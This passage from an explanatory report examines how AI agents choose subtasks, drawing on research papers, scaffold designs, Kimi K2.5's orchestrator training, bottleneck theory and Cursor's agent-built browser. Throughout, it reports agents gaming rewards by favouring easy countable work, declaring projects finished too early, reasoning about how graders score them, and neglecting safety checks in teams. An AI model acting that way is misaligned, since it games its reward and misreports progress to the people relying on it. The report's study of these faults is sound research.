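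For subtask choice, the fixed questions would be saved states from long projects, each stopping just before the agent chooses between an easy subtask and a blocking one. Each state would have a second version in which the easy subtask takes much more work but matters just as much. The test would measure how much more often the agent picks that subtask in the first version than in the second. Every checkpoint would need to be tested on the same states, because a better-trained agent gets into different situations in its own runs, which alone might change its choices. With 512 states and one choice in each, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so small differences in results between rewards could be due to chance.

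Training also changes what the agent can do, and therefore which choice is right. So the researchers need to force each checkpoint to attempt the blocking subtasks, then calculate that checkpoint's regret from its own success rates.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The preference exists at the start and hardly changes under any reward | It came from pre-training or fine-tuning |
| It grows only with a point per finished subtask | Partial credit creates it |
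| It grows only with discounting | Discounting creates it |
| It persists with outcome rewards and shrinks with hindsight scores | Equal credit preserves it but doesn't create it |
| It grows with short tasks and not with long ones | The training tasks create it |

An agent might also pick countable subtasks because it has learned to reason about how the grader will score it. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes this reasoning more likely. To test for this reasoning in real models, Apollo Research and OpenAI took checkpoints from different stages of training and taught them that the grader and another authority, such as the user, favored different things. They then examined which one each checkpoint tried to satisfy. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect seen in OpenAI's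 model. Researchers could similarly teach an agent that its grader ignores the number of finished subtasks, then check whether it still chooses the easy ones.

None of the training studies described here ran the full experiment on subtask choice. Soubki and colleagues used the closest design, but they measured deference to hints. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help with the analysis. Researchers could begin with Olmo 3 without training a model themselves, because its developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Testing both checkpoints on the same saved states would show whether the preference changed during that stage, but not which part of the training changed it.

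## Checking a planning scaffold against the critical path

Few evaluators can retrain a model, but most can change its scaffold. Adding a planning stage is a common remedy for agents that go wrong on long projects. Whether planning helps an agent choose subtasks well depends partly on what information the model has when it chooses.

### What the model sees when it chooses

The simplest kind of plan is a to-do list. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that splits an everyday request, such as revising a slide deck, into a list of up to six subtasks and works through them in order. During each subtask, the model has the original request and the results of earlier subtasks, but the planner fixed the order at the start, when it had the least information about the project. A subtask's position in the list is the only sign of its importance. A final check compares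 the finished product with the request and can trigger repairs. This may catch a missing subtask, but only after the agent has worked through the others.

On 104 tasks, the model GLM-5.2 scored 0.771 on average with neither the list nor the final check, about 0.804 with either one, and 0.821 with both. The list added about 10 minutes per task and the check about 2. These comparisons add or remove the whole list, so they can't show whether its order was good. The gain may come from giving the model shorter and clearer instructions.

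A feature list leaves the choice of the next task open for longer. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, describes a scaffold (or "harness") that uses one. In the first session, the agent expands the user's request into a list of features and marks them all as failing. The list for a copy of the claude.ai website had more than 200. In each later session, the agent starts with an empty context, reads the progress notes and picks the highest-priority unfinished feature. But the sample entry has no field for priority or dependencies, only a category, a description, the steps of a test and whether the feature passes it. The agent therefore has to judge importance in each new session from the descriptions or the order of the list.

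Anthropic wrote the list to stop agents from attempting the whole app at once or declaring it finished too early, which are different faults from picking the wrong feature. A list of pass marks may lead agents to choose badly, since an easy feature adds as much to the count as one the rest of the app relies on. An evaluator could test this by adding two fields to each feature, one for what it unlocks and one for its value, and checking whether the agent's choices change.

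A dependency graph records which subtasks must finish before others can start. *Neural Agent Compiler* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that scaffolds such as LLMCompiler primarily track these hard prerequisites. In the seven-task project, such a graph shows that the data pipeline and all three tidying jobs are ready at hour 0. Without durations, it can't show that the pipeline has no slack while each tidying job has 10 hours of slack. A scaffold that also stored estimated durations could calculate the slack and print it beside each ready subtask.

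It can also be better to delay a subtask that is ready to start. Yan and colleagues call this a soft dependency, and give the example of a travel agent that could already draft an itinerary but waits for a hotel search that may reveal booking restrictions. Their scheduler predicts whether the agent should act now, wait, or prepare something reversible. With Gemma 4 31B, it completed 276 of 417 tasks on the AppWorld benchmark, compared with 191 for a standard agent without it. The scheduler makes this decision once per task, about a subtask that the surrounding software has already picked, so the result concerns when to start a subtask, not which one to choose.

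The fourth kind of scaffold has a planner that rewrites the remaining plan after each result. When it chooses the next subtask, this planner has the most information about what has failed, how long things actually took, and what new work has appeared. It still has to infer which subtask matters most, unless the prompt asks it to estimate importance.

Anthropic later built a scaffold that revises only the details of the plan. A planner expands a short request into a full specification, and a generator then builds one feature at a time. Before each feature, the generator and a separate evaluator agent agree on what will count as done, and the evaluator sends the work back if it falls short. The generator therefore gets detailed feedback on the current feature, but little about whether it should have built another one first. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped dividing the work into single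 features because the model could manage without it. Anthropic kept the planner because, without one, the generator started building immediately and produced an app with fewer features.

Some teams of agents have no planner. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler together. An agent claimed a task by creating a file named after it, which stopped two agents from doing the same task but didn't show how important the task was. Carlini reports that in most cases an agent picked up the "next most obvious" problem.

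| Scaffold | Information about importance at the moment of choice |
|---|---|
| To-do list | The position of each subtask in a list written at the start |
| Feature list | Descriptions and pass marks, plus a priority if someone recorded one |
| Dependency graph | What is ready and what it unlocks, plus slack if the graph has durations |
| Revising planner | The latest results, and whatever the planner infers from them |

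### Agents often depart from their plans

Even a good plan helps only if the agent follows it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan, then gave it to a generic executor that reasons, acts and looks at the result one step at a time. A program then checked whether the agent had completed the plan's steps in order, allowing extra actions in between.

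Depending on the model, agents kept to their plans in 12–27% of runs on household and software tasks, and in 28–68% on two web-browsing benchmarks. Longer plans fared worse. Gemma-4-26B kept to about half of its household plans with four or five steps, 5% of those with six or seven, and none of the longer ones. (There were few very long plans in some of the tests.)

Departing from a plan isn't always a mistake. An agent that puts two pencils in a drawer in the opposite order from its plan loses nothing, and one that drops a step it finds unnecessary improves on the plan. So the figures show that a plan is a poor record of what an agent did, but they don't measure how often the departures did harm.

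Oota and colleagues also built executors that enforce the structure of the plan. Success on the household tasks rose from 48% to 92%, and on the software tasks from 36% to 44%. The best approach for the household tasks carried out several candidate plans and kept the most promising run, so some of that gain may come from having several attempts. Enforcement can't fix a bad plan: if the planner puts the tidying first, the executor will tidy first. When the models had to choose among four ways of planning, every model did worse on every benchmark than if it had always used the best single way.

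### Rebuilding the project from the log

An audit of a scaffold should therefore start from what the agent did. The following procedure works for one agent or several:

1. List what the final result needs, working from the user's brief and before reading the agent's plan.
2. Divide the log into subtasks, and note when each one started and finished and who worked on it. For a team, the log must also record when the main agent created each subagent, what it asked for, what came back and how it combined the results. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, sets out the events such a log should hold, including the decision to stop.
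3. Connect two subtasks if the second used something that the first produced, such as a file, a trained model or a decision. Doing one after the other doesn't make them dependent. If the agent did a subtask twice, enter it twice.
4. Add anything from the first step that the agent never did, with an estimated duration.
5. Calculate the critical path, using the durations in the log.
6. Report how much of the early effort went into the critical path, how long critical subtasks waited after they were ready, and the ratio of the actual duration to the shortest possible one for the same number of agents.

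The seven-task project illustrates these figures. Its critical path runs from the pipeline through the training code and experiments to the write-up. "Early" here means the first 4 hours.

| Run | Early effort on the critical path | Critical subtasks' wait while ready | Actual ÷ shortest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, critical path first | 50% | 0 hours | 14 ÷ 14 = 1.00 |
| Two agents, shortest subtask first | 25% | 2 hours | 16 ÷ 14 = 1.14 |
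| One agent, critical path first | 100% | 0 hours | 20 ÷ 20 = 1.00 |
| One agent, shortest subtask first | 0% | 6 hours | 20 ÷ 20 = 1.00 |

With two agents, 50% is the best possible share, because only one of them can work on the chain at a time. An evaluator who expected 100% would mark down a perfect schedule. Evaluators should compare the share with the highest share the team could have reached.

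With one agent, the ratio is 1.00 whatever the order of tasks, so it doesn't identify the agent that tidied first and would have had no experiments to show at a 14-hour deadline. The other two figures reflect the difference, but not whether it mattered. If there was no deadline and nothing to run in the background, the pipeline's 6-hour wait did the user no harm. A bad figure is therefore a reason to review the choices behind it with the earlier checklist, but it doesn't prove they were wrong.

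Taking the durations from the log keeps slow work from raising the ratio. If the agent took 9 hours over experiments that should have taken 5, those 9 hours count in both the actual and the shortest duration, so the ratio still reflects only idle time and the order of the subtasks. But this also hides unnecessary work, because the shortest schedule includes everything the agent did. The ratio is therefore worth calculating again with only the subtasks that the final result used. If the write-up never needed the tidying, a lone agent could have delivered it at hour 14. The agent that tidied first delivered it at hour 20, for a ratio of 1.43.

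For a large team, the shortest possible duration may be too hard to calculate. The evaluator can instead use a lower limit, which is the greater of the critical path's length and the total work divided by the number of agents. If the true shortest duration is longer than this limit, the ratio makes the team look worse than it was. Before faulting any choice, the evaluator should also redo the calculation with the estimates available at the time.

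The first step of the procedure, listing what the result needs, matters more than the arithmetic. Suppose the research agent that had ten hours to compare two training methods lists only the pilot data, the plots and the documentation in its plan. In a network drawn from that plan, the plots and documentation are on the critical path. The agent starts on them immediately and never pauses, so it spends all its early effort on the critical path, leaves no critical subtask waiting and has a ratio of 1.00. But the company still doesn't know which method is better, because the plan left out the comparison.

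Drawing the network from the log instead of the plan doesn't solve this, since the log contains only what the agent did. Missing subtasks have to come from another source, such as the brief, successful runs by other agents, or a person who has done similar work. Agents do leave things out, as Anthropic found when it removed the planner and got a smaller app.

### Kimi's Critical Steps

One developer has already put a measure based on the critical path into training. Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in early 2026, can act as an orchestrator, which means that it divides a task among subagents and combines their results. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) models a run as a series of stages. In each stage, the main agent takes one or more steps, and any subagents that it starts then work side by side. The stage lasts as long as its slowest subagent, so

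Critical Steps = sum over stages of (main-agent steps + steps in the longest subagent branch).

Suppose the main agent takes 2 steps and starts three subagents, which need 10, 4 and 4 steps. It then takes 1 step and starts two more, which need 5 each. The first stage counts as 2 + 10 = 12 and the second as 1 + 5 = 6, for a total of 18 critical steps. The agents took 31 steps altogether.

If the orchestrator can split the 10-step branch into two of 5, the first stage falls to 7 steps and the total to 13, although the agents still take 31 steps between them. Splitting one of the 4-step branches would leave the total at 18, because the 10-step branch would still finish last. The measure therefore rewards the orchestrator for finding and dividing the longest branch.

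Carlini's team needed this kind of split. While the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, 16 agents could work on 16 different problems. But compiling the Linux kernel was one big task. With no separate tasks to choose from, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini created separate tasks by compiling most of the kernel's files with an existing compiler and only a random selection with the new one, so that different agents ran into different bugs.

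Critical Steps measures the schedule that the orchestrator chose, which may not be the best one for the project. In the example, suppose the second group of subagents needed only the results of the two 4-step branches. The orchestrator could then have started that group without waiting for the 10-step branch. The two chains would have taken 2 + 10 = 12 steps and 2 + 4 + 1 + 5 = 12 steps, so everything would have finished after 12 steps instead of 18. An evaluator who wants to find such delays has to work out which tasks depended on which.

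A step is also not a unit of time, so for projects with long training runs an evaluator should use hours.

### How Kimi trained its orchestrator

During training, the Kimi Team limited runs by critical steps instead of total steps. Under a limit of 20, the team in the example would finish with steps left over, while a lone agent doing the same work would reach the limit about two-thirds of the way through. The training tasks, such as searching many independent sources, were also hard to finish one step at a time. The prompts contained no instruction to divide the work.

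Training updated only the orchestrator. The subagents were fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and training treated their reports as outside information. The Kimi Team did this because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which subagents worked well. Fixing the subagents also helps an evaluator, because better results must then come from how the orchestrator divides, assigns and combines the work. Measuring those results is close to measuring prioritization quality by itself.

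The reward had three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (reward for starting subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks that subagents finish) + (quality of the final result).

The first part counters what the Kimi Team calls serial collapse, where the orchestrator does everything itself instead of delegating. But rewarding the orchestrator for using subagents encourages it to start many of them without dividing the work usefully, so the second part rewards finished subtasks.

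That second part resembles the partial credit that can teach an agent to prefer easy work. Suppose an orchestrator can choose between a plan with easy subtasks, all of which its subagents finish, and a plan with harder ones, of which they finish 60%. The easy plan produces a correct final answer 50% of the time and the harder plan 55%. If λ₂ is 0.2 and both plans use the same number of subagents, the easy plan earns 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70 and the harder one 0.12 + 0.55 = 0.67, so the orchestrator would learn to hand out easy work.

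The Kimi Team avoids making this permanent by reducing λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training. In the example, the harder plan earns more once λ₂ falls below 0.125, and by the end only the final result counts. Kimi's announcement describes this as encouraging parallel work early, then shifting the focus to success. Habits learned under the bonus may still outlast it, since the orchestrator may have stopped trying harder subtasks by then. An evaluator could check by testing versions of the model from before and after the bonus disappears.

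In searches that cover many items, the trained system was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its score for finding the right items rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. The accuracy gain matters because Critical Steps doesn't measure whether the subtasks were worth doing. An orchestrator that takes one step to start 20 subagents, each of which spends 5 steps looking up irrelevant facts, uses only 6 critical steps. It would score better than the team in the example, even if that team had answered the user's question.

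### Running more agents at once

An extra parallel branch adds no time to a run unless it is the longest, so an orchestrator can run many subagents at once without saving much time. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks of eight types. It measured the average number of subagents running at once and, separately, how much longer the run would have taken if the subagents had worked one after another.

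Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with only a moderate number. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the orchestrators avoided needless waiting and repeated work. Kimi K2.5's accuracy averaged 32.8, well below GPT-5.4's 50.5. SwarmBench may have put it at a disadvantage by not letting the main agent use tools itself, which Kimi's orchestrator could do in training. Newer models have since come out, but running more agents in parallel still doesn't necessarily save more time.

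Speedup can also mislead, because duplicated work can raise it. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) calculates speedup as total steps divided by critical steps, which gives 1.72 for the team with 31 total steps and 18 critical ones. If the orchestrator adds a fourth subagent in the first stage that repeats another subagent's 10-step search, total steps rise to 41 and critical steps stay at 18. The speedup rises to 2.28, although the team finishes no sooner and learns nothing new. The paper points out this weakness and reports speedup together with accuracy, critical steps and tokens used.

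In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues changed how subagents receive credit. In ordinary team training, every subagent gets the same credit for the team's result, even if its own report was misleading. Wu and colleagues had a judge label each report helpful, neutral or harmful. Helpful reports no longer lost credit when the team failed, and harmful ones no longer gained credit when it succeeded. The team was rewarded only for correct final answers, with no bonus for speed.

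On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, this raised accuracy by 2.49 percentage points over training with shared credit and lowered critical steps by 24.5%. The shorter path doesn't prove that the main agent got better at choosing subtasks, because Wu and colleagues trained it together with the subagents. They suggest that more reliable reports may have spared the team some repeat searches. Measuring how much of the improvement came from better choices would require pairing the trained main agent with the old subagents, and the old main agent with the trained subagents.

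### Whether a planning stage finds the right work

An evaluator can't tell from any of these measures whether the agent overlooked the most useful subtask. One way to check is to use projects where people have already decided what needed doing. In *CodeTaste*, Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) did this with refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. They collected 100 large refactorings by human developers from 87 code repositories and gave agents the code as it was before each refactoring.

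In one version of the test, the agent got a detailed description of the refactoring, about 1,900 characters long on average. In the other, it got only an area to improve, described in about 38 characters. Thillen and colleagues then ran each repository's tests to see whether the code still worked, and checked whether the old patterns were gone and the new ones were present. They combined the results into an alignment score.

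The best agent scored 69.6% when given the detailed description, while GPT-5.2 scored 7.9% when told only which area to improve. Agents could evidently carry out many of these refactorings but rarely chose them on their own. They tended instead to take shortcuts and make small, insufficient changes, which is consistent with a preference for easy work.

Agents scored higher when they had to propose a refactoring before implementing it. But the best score was only 20.6%, even when the researchers selected the proposal closest to the human refactoring, which a user couldn't do without already knowing the answer. Better selection among the agents' own proposals would therefore have closed only a small part of the gap to 69.6%. Most of the time, the human refactoring was probably not among the proposals, or the agent had described it too vaguely to implement it fully.

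A low score doesn't always mean a bad choice, since there is often more than one good way to reorganise code. Thillen and colleagues removed rules that enforced arbitrary details, such as the exact name of a new class, but an agent that found a different but equally useful refactoring would still score badly. The developers may also have had reasons that weren't visible in the code, such as a feature they planned to add next. An evaluator could deal with both problems by asking the project's developers to rate the agents' proposals without knowing which one was carried out.

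## Finding the bottleneck in a team of agents

Critical path analysis suits a single project with a clear end. A large team of agents can work more like a factory, where hundreds of similar tasks pass through the same few stages. Anyone evaluating such a team needs to know which stage is holding up the rest.

Eliyahu Goldratt, a business consultant, introduced his *theory of constraints* in *The Goal* (1984), a novel about a plant manager that he wrote with Jeff Cox. According to the theory, very few constraints, often just one, limit what a system can produce at any given time. The *bottleneck* is the stage or resource whose capacity sets this limit, so speeding up any other stage does not increase the final output.

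### The five focusing steps

Suppose a team's agents write 30 patches (small changes to code) an hour. Its automated tests can handle 20 an hour, and its merging step, which combines patches into the shared code, can handle 8, so the team's output is 8 patches an hour. If the team doubles the number of agents writing patches, they produce 60 an hour, but the output is still 8.

The extra patches only lengthen the queues. In an eight-hour day, the original team writes 240 patches, tests 160 and merges 64, which leaves 80 waiting for tests and 96 waiting to merge. A patch that joins the merge queue at the end of the day will wait 12 hours, and by then other merges may have changed the code around it.

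Goldratt gave five steps for dealing with a bottleneck:

1. *Identify it.* A growing queue is a clue, but here the tests have one too. The team can check by changing one stage at a time. Faster tests would leave output at 8, so the tests aren't the bottleneck.
2. *Exploit it*, which means getting the most out of its existing capacity. If a quarter of the patches that reach merging duplicate earlier ones, only 6 of the 8 merged each hour are useful. Removing duplicates beforehand raises useful output to 8.
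3. *Subordinate everything else to it.* The writers should slow to about 8 patches an hour, plus a small reserve so that merging never runs out of work. Spare agents can make merging easier, for instance by splitting up files that many patches change.
4. *Elevate it* by adding capacity. Raising merging from 8 to 16 patches an hour doubles the output. Raising it to 25 increases output only to 20, because the tests become the bottleneck.
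5. *Start again*, and look for rules that suited the old bottleneck. If the writers still keep to 8 patches an hour, output will stay at 8 however fast the merging is.

The bottleneck affects which subtask an agent should choose. When merging is the bottleneck, an agent that writes patches can raise the team's output by speeding up merging, but not by finishing another patch, even though the patch is tractable. The critical path wouldn't show this difference if the patches don't depend on each other.

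When there isn't time to merge every patch, the team should compare their value per minute of merging time. Suppose a small patch is worth 10 points and takes 5 minutes to merge, while a large one is worth 16 and takes 10. An hour of merging small patches is then worth 120 points, and an hour of merging large ones is worth 96. With several constraints at once, this rule can pick the wrong mix. Alexandre Linhares showed in 2009 that the rule is unlikely to find the best mix in general, because if it did, it would efficiently solve a problem that most computer scientists think has no efficient solution.

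### Shared resources and pooled safety time

Goldratt extended the theory to projects in another novel, *Critical Chain* (1997). The *critical chain* is the longest sequence of subtasks when subtasks must wait for shared workers and equipment as well as for their dependencies. The seven-task project has a critical path of 14 hours, but for a lone agent its critical chain is 20 hours, because the agent must do every subtask in turn. Two independent 5-hour experiments have a critical path of 5 hours, but they take 10 hours if both need the same cluster.

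Critical chain scheduling also pools safety time. Suppose four subtasks follow one another, and each has an even chance of finishing within 4 hours. A cautious planner might allow 6 hours for each, or 24 in total. Goldratt's method allows 4 hours for each and puts one buffer at the end of the project. If delays are independent, the four subtasks are unlikely to all run late, so the buffer can be smaller than the 8 hours of padding it replaces. A common rule squares the padding removed from each subtask, adds the squares, and takes the square root. This gives a buffer of √(4 × 2²) = 4 hours and a plan of 20 hours. But if a slow cluster delays all four subtasks, 4 hours may not be enough.

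Advocates say the method makes projects 10–50% faster or cheaper, but the evidence is weak. Tzvi Raz, Robert Barnes and Dov Dvir (2003) found valuable ideas in it but warned against abandoning conventional project management for it. Mahesh Gupta and Doug Snyder reviewed the theory of constraints as a whole in 2009 and concluded that it needed more case studies linking it to better financial results.

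It is also hard to tell which part of the method produces any gain. Companies that adopt it are supposed to stop moving workers back and forth between projects. A worker who alternates hourly between two 10-hour projects finishes them at hours 19 and 20, while a worker who finishes one before starting the other completes them at hours 10 and 20. A company could get that improvement without any buffers.

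For agents, the point about shared resources probably matters more than the pooling. Goldratt's method assumes that people pad their estimates and then waste the padding. The agents in *BAGEN* more often underestimated the remaining work, so there may be little padding to pool. An evaluator would have to add a buffer to the agents' estimates instead.

### Cursor's browser project

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, tried several ways of organising agents while building a web browser called FastRender. Wilson Lin, a Cursor engineer, first described them in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) and added much of the detail in *Towards self-driving codebases* (February 2026).

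The project began with a single agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, that wrote a plan and tried to carry it out. It lost track of its work, got stuck on complicated details and often announced success far too early. Lin then had the agent draw up a dependency graph and manually started other agents on parts of it. They got through more work, but the results weren't much better, partly because the agents couldn't communicate.

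A group of agents with equal status claimed tasks through a shared file, which an agent could change only while it held a lock. Agents kept the lock too long or failed to release it, so 20 agents got only as much done as one to three would have. The lock was the bottleneck, so adding more agents wouldn't have helped.

Cursor then let agents read the file freely, and rejected an agent's change only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This reduced the overhead, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None took responsibility for making a whole feature work, and the project went long periods without progress.

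So Cursor separated the roles. A planner set out the work, an executor handed tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round had to wait for its slowest worker, and the plan was hard to change mid-round. If 19 workers finish in an hour and the twentieth takes five, the other 19 sit idle for a total of 76 of the team's 100 agent-hours.

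Letting the executor plan continuously removed the wait, but then the executor had too much to do. It had to plan, research, hand out tasks, check on workers, review code and merge it. It began doing the work itself instead of running agents, and declaring the project finished too soon.

The final design divides that job. A root planner is responsible for the whole project but writes no code. It can hand responsibility for parts of it to subplanners, which create tasks for workers. Each worker has its own copy of the code and reports its concerns and findings along with its results, so a planner can adjust without waiting for the other workers.

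Cursor had also added an integrator to control quality and resolve conflicts between changes. This single integrator became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers, much like the merging step in the example. Cursor removed it instead of speeding it up, because the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves. Cursor also dropped a rule that every change had to be free of errors, because a single typo could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once. The code then usually contained a few errors, but agents soon fixed them.

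Once Cursor had limited the agents' memory use, the computer's disk became the next bottleneck, because hundreds of agents were compiling the same large program. In a later run, the agents split the code into many self-contained parts, which cut compile time and increased throughput several-fold.

At its peak, the system made about 1,000 commits (saved changes) an hour, but commits are a poor measure of progress on a browser. Goldratt measured a factory's throughput by what it sells rather than what it makes. Cursor's early instructions used vague phrases such as "spec implementation", and agents worked in depth on rarely used features. More workers or faster merging would only have produced more of those features, so the instructions had to change first.

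### How much the browser proves

These accounts come from a company that sells coding agents, and they include no controlled comparison of the designs. Outside reviewers were impressed by the project's scale but often not by the browser itself. Simon Willison (2026), an independent researcher, noted in a blog post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the published code at first had no build instructions and was failing its own automated checks. After Cursor fixed the instructions, Willison got the browser running and found that web pages were legible but had obvious glitches.

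Buntz (2026), in *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*, collects harsher judgements. Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain the Servo browser engine, called the code "a tangle of spaghetti". Software Improvement Group, a company that rates code, gave it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of the systems it measures. Buntz also questions the claim that the agents built the browser from scratch, because the code used existing software, including Servo. In an interview with Lin, Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, learned that one agent had added an existing JavaScript engine because others hadn't finished the project's own. (As a temporary way around a bottleneck, that was arguably a good choice.)

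The amount of code isn't evidence of quality either. Red Hot Cyber quotes Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, who pointed out that FastRender has roughly three million lines, while Servo and another browser project, Ladybird, do much more with about a million each. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes a simpler browser of 20,000 lines that one person built with one agent in three days.

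Cursor never intended FastRender for everyday use. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jonas Nelle, a Cursor engineer, as saying he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today". The criticism also has little bearing on whether the equal agents avoided hard tasks. The evidence that they did is Lin's observation, which includes no counts.

*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes a better comparison that Cursor ran later, in which old and new versions of its system each rebuilt the database program SQLite from its documentation, with the same models and time budget. The new version passed more of a hidden set of tests with every combination of models. Using Grok 4.5, it reached 80% in four hours, while Cursor had to pause the old version before the end of its second hour. According to Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog,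 the old version had by then made 68,000 commits, which could be mistaken for rapid progress, but it had also run into more than 70,000 merge conflicts. The new version had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

Because the models were the same, this is good evidence that organisation affects a team's output. But Cursor changed many things at once, including the software that stores and merges the code, so we can't tell from the comparison which change mattered or whether agents took on harder tasks.

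### Why the equal agents avoided hard tasks

Lin blames the lack of hierarchy, and the tasks that agents took on did change after Cursor separated the roles. But Cursor was also changing its models and prompts, and Lin writes that prompts matter more than the models or the scaffold. The workers in the final design also don't choose their tasks, so they might still prefer easy work but can no longer choose it.

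Making small changes may have been sensible. A large change touches more files and is more likely to conflict with another agent's work, so an agent could avoid it for that reason rather than because it takes more effort. An experiment could separate these reasons by keeping the models and prompts fixed and varying only how likely large changes are to cause conflicts.

Equal agents don't always avoid hard problems. The 16 agents on Carlini's compiler project, who also had no planner, produced a 100,000-line program that can compile the Linux kernel, for just under $20,000. Each task had its own lock, so an agent claiming one didn't hold up agents working on others. The agents could also tell clearly from large sets of tests when they had solved each problem. But they used a newer model than Cursor's first agents did, so it's unclear whether the tests or the locks made the difference.

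Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence about ownership in *Aligning AI Teams*, because they kept the task and model the same and changed how the team was organised. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because treating 27 of 100 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

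The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, and ran most versions about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. The table compares each arrangement with the ordinary team across all five models. The last column gives the share of the gain that disappears once the analysis accounts for these three behaviours.

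| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any file. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible didn't close the gap. At Cursor, a standard that applied to every agent led many of them to fix the same error. Making one agent responsible can prevent both neglect and duplicated work.

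The percentages in the last column are weaker evidence than the gains, because the researchers decided which teams had a safety lead but not which runs tested or fixed the program. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for them. In a second task, recommending news articles, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Claude Opus 4.7. All five models were versions of Claude.

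The coders were keeping to their assigned modules, which is normally what a user wants, so none of this shows a preference for easy work. Cursor's agents may have neglected hard tasks for a similar reason, though training may also have played a part.

Naming a leader doesn't fix every team. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that each worked for a different user but shared resources. A designated leader and clear priorities helped when the agents shared a budget. Agents placing group food orders instead did better when they couldn't order until they had read their messages.

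### Where agents differ from machines

Buying another factory machine can be expensive, so it makes sense to get the most out of a bottleneck machine first. Copying an agent is cheap and takes seconds, so the number of agents is less likely to be the bottleneck than something all the copies share, such as a file, a disk or a set of tests.

An idle agent also costs almost nothing, so a team loses little by making its writers wait. But a scaffold can keep agents busy. Carlini's scaffold started a new session whenever one ended, and agents left alone would spend hours running tests. Carlini added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of the tests, with a different sample for each agent. At 10%, each agent saves most of its testing time, and 16 independent samples would together include about 81% of the tests (1 − 0.9¹⁶).

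More capacity may not help if the bottleneck is a problem that the agents can't solve. To start Linux on ordinary PC processors, the compiler had to produce a piece of code no larger than 32 kilobytes. Its output was over 60 kilobytes, and Carlini tried hard to fix this but couldn't. The finished compiler uses an existing compiler for that step. If each attempt at such a problem had a 5% chance of working, at least one of sixteen independent attempts would succeed 56% of the time. But if every copy of the model fails for the same reason, the chance stays at 5%.

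The bottleneck may also be a person. Buntz reports that Jordan Topoleski, Cursor's chief operating officer, described an insurance company whose code review and merging were breaking down because its output had risen from about 150,000 lines of code a week to 800,000. In another Cursor project, agents added 266,000 lines to Cursor's own code in a little over three weeks, and Lin wrote that the change still needed careful review. A person checking 500 lines an hour would need more than 13 working weeks to review those lines. Writing faster would not shorten the wait, but the agents could shorten it by making fewer or clearer changes.

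Finally, unlike factory machines, agents can choose what to work on. If simple patches take 3 minutes to merge and hard ones take 15, a team that switches from hard patches to simple ones raises its output from 4 an hour to 20. It appears to have widened its bottleneck, but it has only avoided the hard work. An evaluator should therefore compare teams on the same list of patches, or weight each patch by its importance.

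## Benchmarks that measure choosing apart from doing

An agent's final score depends both on which subtasks it picks and on how well it does them. Suppose Agent X and Agent Y each answer the company's research question in 45% of their runs. Agent X starts the decisive comparison in 90% of its runs but completes only half of the comparisons it starts. Agent Y starts it in only half of its runs but completes 90% of them. If both always started the comparison, Agent X would rise to 50% and Agent Y to 90%. Better planning would therefore help Agent Y much more, which can't be seen from their final scores.

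*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) points out that when a benchmark makes agents carry out their plans in a real environment, slow networks and failing tools can also mask how well the agents plan.

To get around this, researchers have given every model the same executor, set scheduling problems that a program can check, or compared models' judgements with those of experts and with later citations. The designs differ in what counts as the right answer, which largely determines what they could reveal about a preference for easy subtasks.

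### One coding agent for every model

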